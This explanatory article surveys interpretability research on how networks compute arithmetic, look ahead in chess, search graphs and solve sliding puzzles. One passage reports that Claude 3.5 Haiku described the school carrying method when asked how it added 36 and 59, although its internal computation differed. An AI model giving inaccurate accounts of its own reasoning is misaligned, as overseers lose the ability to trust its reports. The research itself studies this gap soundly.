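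Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what PSI's research system contributed to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof compared with the Anthropic model. One way to find out would be to give the same model the same problem and the same number of tokens without the system, and then to run the system with a weaker model. If the model found the proof alone, that would show it didn't need the system. If it failed, the missing part could be the division of work among many instances, the feedback from Lean or the number of attempts, and each of these would need its own test.

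## What trained networks compute: arithmetic, chess and sliding tiles

A model can get an answer right by remembering it, by using a rule of thumb or by following a general method. Scores alone often don't show which it did, so some researchers look inside the network.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and thousands of neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in that information. A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job, such as adding two numbers.

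To find a circuit, researchers often swap activity between two runs of the model. They might run it on "21 + 17 =" and record the activity of every component, then run it on "226 − 68 =" but give one component its activity from the first run. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158, that component matters for the calculation. To test a whole circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it with an average. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is enough to produce the answer.

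A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as a carried digit, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can only find out whether it does by changing the activity and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole method that a small one-layer network had learned for adding numbers modulo 113, that is, finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

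At first the network memorised the training pairs, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to treat numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It places the number *a* at an angle of w*a*, where

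w = 2πk / 113

and k is the number of times the points go round the circle between 0 and 113. To add b, it rotates the point by a further wb, using the identity

cos(w(*a* + b)) = cos(w*a*) cos(wb) − sin(w*a*) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(*a* + b − c)),

which is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.

The network adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because on a single circle some wrong answers land very close to the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so its total is much lower.

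When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's activity, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced parts of the network's calculation with the exact formulas, and it did as well as before or better. The network's method is a general one for the task, although the network can only receive numbers from 0 to 112.

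The method developed gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came while training was removing the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the scores before then would have missed the method.

Researchers can also miss a method by using the wrong mathematics to look for it. Small networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier method than those that add, because earlier analyses used a technique suited to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network that multiplies works by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which equals 1.

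### A bag of heuristics

General language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the circuits that four such models use for the four basic operations in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems with numbers up to 1,000. A few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator together, and neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

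An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple, recognisable rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many rules each add a little to the probability of 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

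They then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer somewhat less support in total. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain the errors. Nor are they slips in a step-by-step procedure, because the model doesn't follow one.

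The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have missed other categories. These models also process a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes digits separately might add differently.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in two 2025 papers on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using features, which are units that tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how these features affected one another as the model added 36 and 59.

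The model works along two main paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "a sum of about 92".
2. The other works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding those digits, which activates one for "a sum ending in 5".

Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes it. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so this method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have been 6 too low and led to 85.

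To check this account, the researchers suppressed individual groups of features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have led to 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the two paths are fairly separate, but the researchers can't fully predict the effect of interfering with one.

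*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. For example, the feature becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model has probably not just memorised sums, since it can use part of the same circuit for a citation.

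When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human-written texts, but had learned a different method for adding. An explanation a model gives after answering is therefore weak evidence of how it got the answer.

The imitation network only approximates the model, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that it may reproduce the model's activity by different means. Their method also doesn't explain how the model selects which tokens to attend to. The suppression experiments are stronger evidence than the diagrams because the researchers ran them on the model itself.

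### Can many rules of thumb make an algorithm?

Both paths for 36 + 59 are rules of thumb, and neither could give the answer alone, but together they form a procedure that is exact under a condition one can state. So finding heuristics inside a model doesn't prove that it lacks an algorithm. Anthropic's researchers say the model has a "graph" of heuristics instead of a bag, because simple rules feed into more precise ones.

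*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the same kind of calculation in terms of circles. It reports that three general-purpose models add with a version of the clock method. For instance, a number's position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit. This is compatible with the bag of heuristics, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number implements a rule of thumb and also forms part of a circle.

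The best evidence for a shared procedure comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, rather than rotating around a circle of 12 months. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, helped it add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

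The researchers confirmed this by copying activity from one question into another. When they copied the activity for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, though it sometimes answered 114.

This showed where some errors occurred. The model often couldn't say which month is twenty months after October. But in 63% of the tests on months questions that it got wrong, its activity contained the correct sum, in this case 30. The model had added correctly and then failed to convert 30 into June, which would have looked like a failure to add if only the answer were visible.

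*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this circuit "a truly general and reliable algorithm". It is general in that the model uses it for several kinds of question. "Reliable" is an overstatement, because Nikankin and colleagues found that a closely related model makes mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. The circuit also handles only small numbers, unlike the method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length.

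### Looking for the carry

The school method of addition works for long numbers because each column needs only two digits and a carry from the column before. A model that used this method should store the carry somewhere, and changing the stored value should change the answer predictably.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B before and after reinforcement learning. Probes could read the carries from both versions about equally well. Dalton then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in 64 pairs of problems. One technique produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases before reinforcement learning and 12.5% after it, while another never produced it.

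The model may therefore not use the carries that the probes can read. Alternatively, Dalton may have changed the wrong part of the network, or the model may store carries in a form too complicated for these techniques.

Transformers can learn to use carries if their training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format forms an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large models use heuristics instead because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, their heuristics are due more to their training than to the limits of the transformer architecture.

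### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs usually search by trying moves and the possible replies to them. In Leela Chess Zero, a neural network guides this search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network alone chooses a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

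Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could see which squares mattered. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only if White has foreseen the rook move.

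The researchers made a small change to each position so that Leela would prefer a different move. They then copied activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Copying the activity for this square would, on average, reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The next most important square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would reduce it only to 37%.

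They also found an attention head that often carried information back from the later move's square to the first move's. Deleting that link, one number out of about 1.5 million, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's next move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, at least in some positions. The researchers chose hard puzzles that Leela solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, while search involves comparing several.

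Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network compares alternative lines of play. In puzzles with two good lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the traces were faint and depended heavily on the type of position.

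A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the same network seems to find the solution and then abandon it, and attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Language models may be failing in a similar way when they notice that a famous puzzle has been changed but still give the original answer.

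### Teaching a transformer to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a much simpler kind of search. Each problem listed one-way connections between points, and the network had to give the next point on a route from the start to the goal. Some logic problems have the same form. Suppose mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice the mammal can shiver, the solver has to go from "mammal" to "warm-blooded" rather than to "has fur".

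How well a transformer learned to look ahead depended heavily on its training problems. Randomly generated networks of points rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a transformer trained on them was unreliable when a problem required five. The researchers then generated hundreds of millions of problems that required different amounts of look-ahead and offered no useful shortcuts, and a six-layer transformer learned to solve these almost perfectly.

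The network had learned to search from every point at once. If the route runs from A through B, C and D to E, the first layer can record that A leads to B and that C leads to D. Later layers join these stretches. The distance covered can double each time, so ten doublings would cover 1,024 steps.

In practice, the method did not extend nearly that far. A network trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also solve those with 13 or 14, but not longer ones. The researchers examined its activity and found that it often joined shorter stretches than it could have. It had enough layers to solve the training problems without doubling the distance every time, so training did not require it to.

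As Saparov and colleagues increased the number of points, fewer of their training runs succeeded, and larger networks didn't help. Writing out the search made the task easier, but the network still had difficulty with large sets. The researchers conclude that standard training won't teach future transformers to search. However, they tested small networks trained to imitate correct steps. The models that solved difficult Sudokus in October 2026 were far larger and had also learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

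Harder training problems can even be counterproductive. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the related task of deciding whether two points are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this when the longest of the shortest routes between connected points is at most

3ᴸ steps,

which is 27 for three layers. If most training problems stay within that limit, the network learns the exact method. Problems beyond it push the network towards a shortcut, which is to judge by how many connections each point has. In experiments, ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers left out the problems that were too large.

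### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The same kind of limit applies to any transformer that answers in one forward pass. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but its input is the output of the layer before it. If a problem requires a long chain of calculations in which each depends on the last, the network may have too few layers to finish it.

Counting steps isn't enough to find the limit, because some chains of steps have shortcuts. The network that joins stretches of route needs only about ten layers for 1,000 steps. Theorists believe that other problems have no such shortcut. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class suited to highly parallel computation. Concluding that particular step-by-step problems fall outside this class also requires the assumption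 that some sequential computations can't be replaced by parallel ones, which is widely believed but unproved.

The result concerns problems that keep growing while the network stays the same. It doesn't rule out that a network with enough layers could solve a puzzle of fixed size, such as the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

A chain of thought removes this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if it can write enough intermediate steps. Saparov and colleagues point out that training may not produce such a transformer.

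### Written and unwritten reasoning

A model can backtrack without writing anything, but it needs repeated computation to do so. It can get the extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models of this kind and read off their provisional answer after each round. The models considered several candidates, settled on one and sometimes changed to another, although nobody had designed them to search.

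In ordinary models, written steps seem to serve as a memory for later calculations. Dalton took versions of Olmo from three stages of training and gave each one the others' written reasoning about addition problems. All three did best with reasoning from the version that had been through reinforcement learning, and they scored about equally when given the same text. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model better at writing useful steps, but not much better at using them.

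Dalton also prevented the final version from attending to parts of its own reasoning. Hiding a sentence that used a carry made little difference, but hiding it together with the sentence that worked out the carry changed the relevant digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair of sentences. The model could presumably recover the carry from either sentence if it lost the other, so an experiment that removes one step at a time could wrongly suggest that no step matters. However, the interference also affected other digits, so losing the carry may not be the whole explanation.

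It is harder to find out how a model decides whether its search is going well. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles by searching and backtracking in writing. They could tell from its activity, better than chance, whether its reasoning was on the right track. But artificially increasing this signal did not consistently improve the reasoning, just as being able to read the carries in Olmo did not give researchers control over that model.

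### Hard sliding puzzles solved and easy ones failed

Even a model that writes long, correct solutions may have learned a method that works only from certain starting points. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT on the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version of the eight-puzzle. The training data contained no ordinary language. Each text listed the tiles on a random starting board, then the moves a conventional program made to solve it, then a full stop.

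After training on a million solutions, Bhatia's model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. In 2,996 cases it made exactly the same moves as the program would have. It can't have memorised its answers, because the puzzle has more than 10 trillion solvable boards, and a million is about 0.00001% of them. Large general models have done much worse on the smaller puzzle.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so these weren't unlucky random choices.

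Random boards are rarely easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, and most need at least 30. A million random boards have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of including the solved board or either of the two boards one move away from it. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels common in its training and fell sharply on easier boards. People usually learn to solve easy boards first, so they would expect anyone who can solve the hard ones to manage the easy ones.

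Yet the model must have made the final move correctly thousands of times, since every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end, and the model solved nearly all of the 3,000 test boards. It failed only when the text began with such a board, so its choice of move must depend on more than the position of the tiles. It may have learned what the program's opening moves usually look like and made similar moves even when the puzzle was almost finished.
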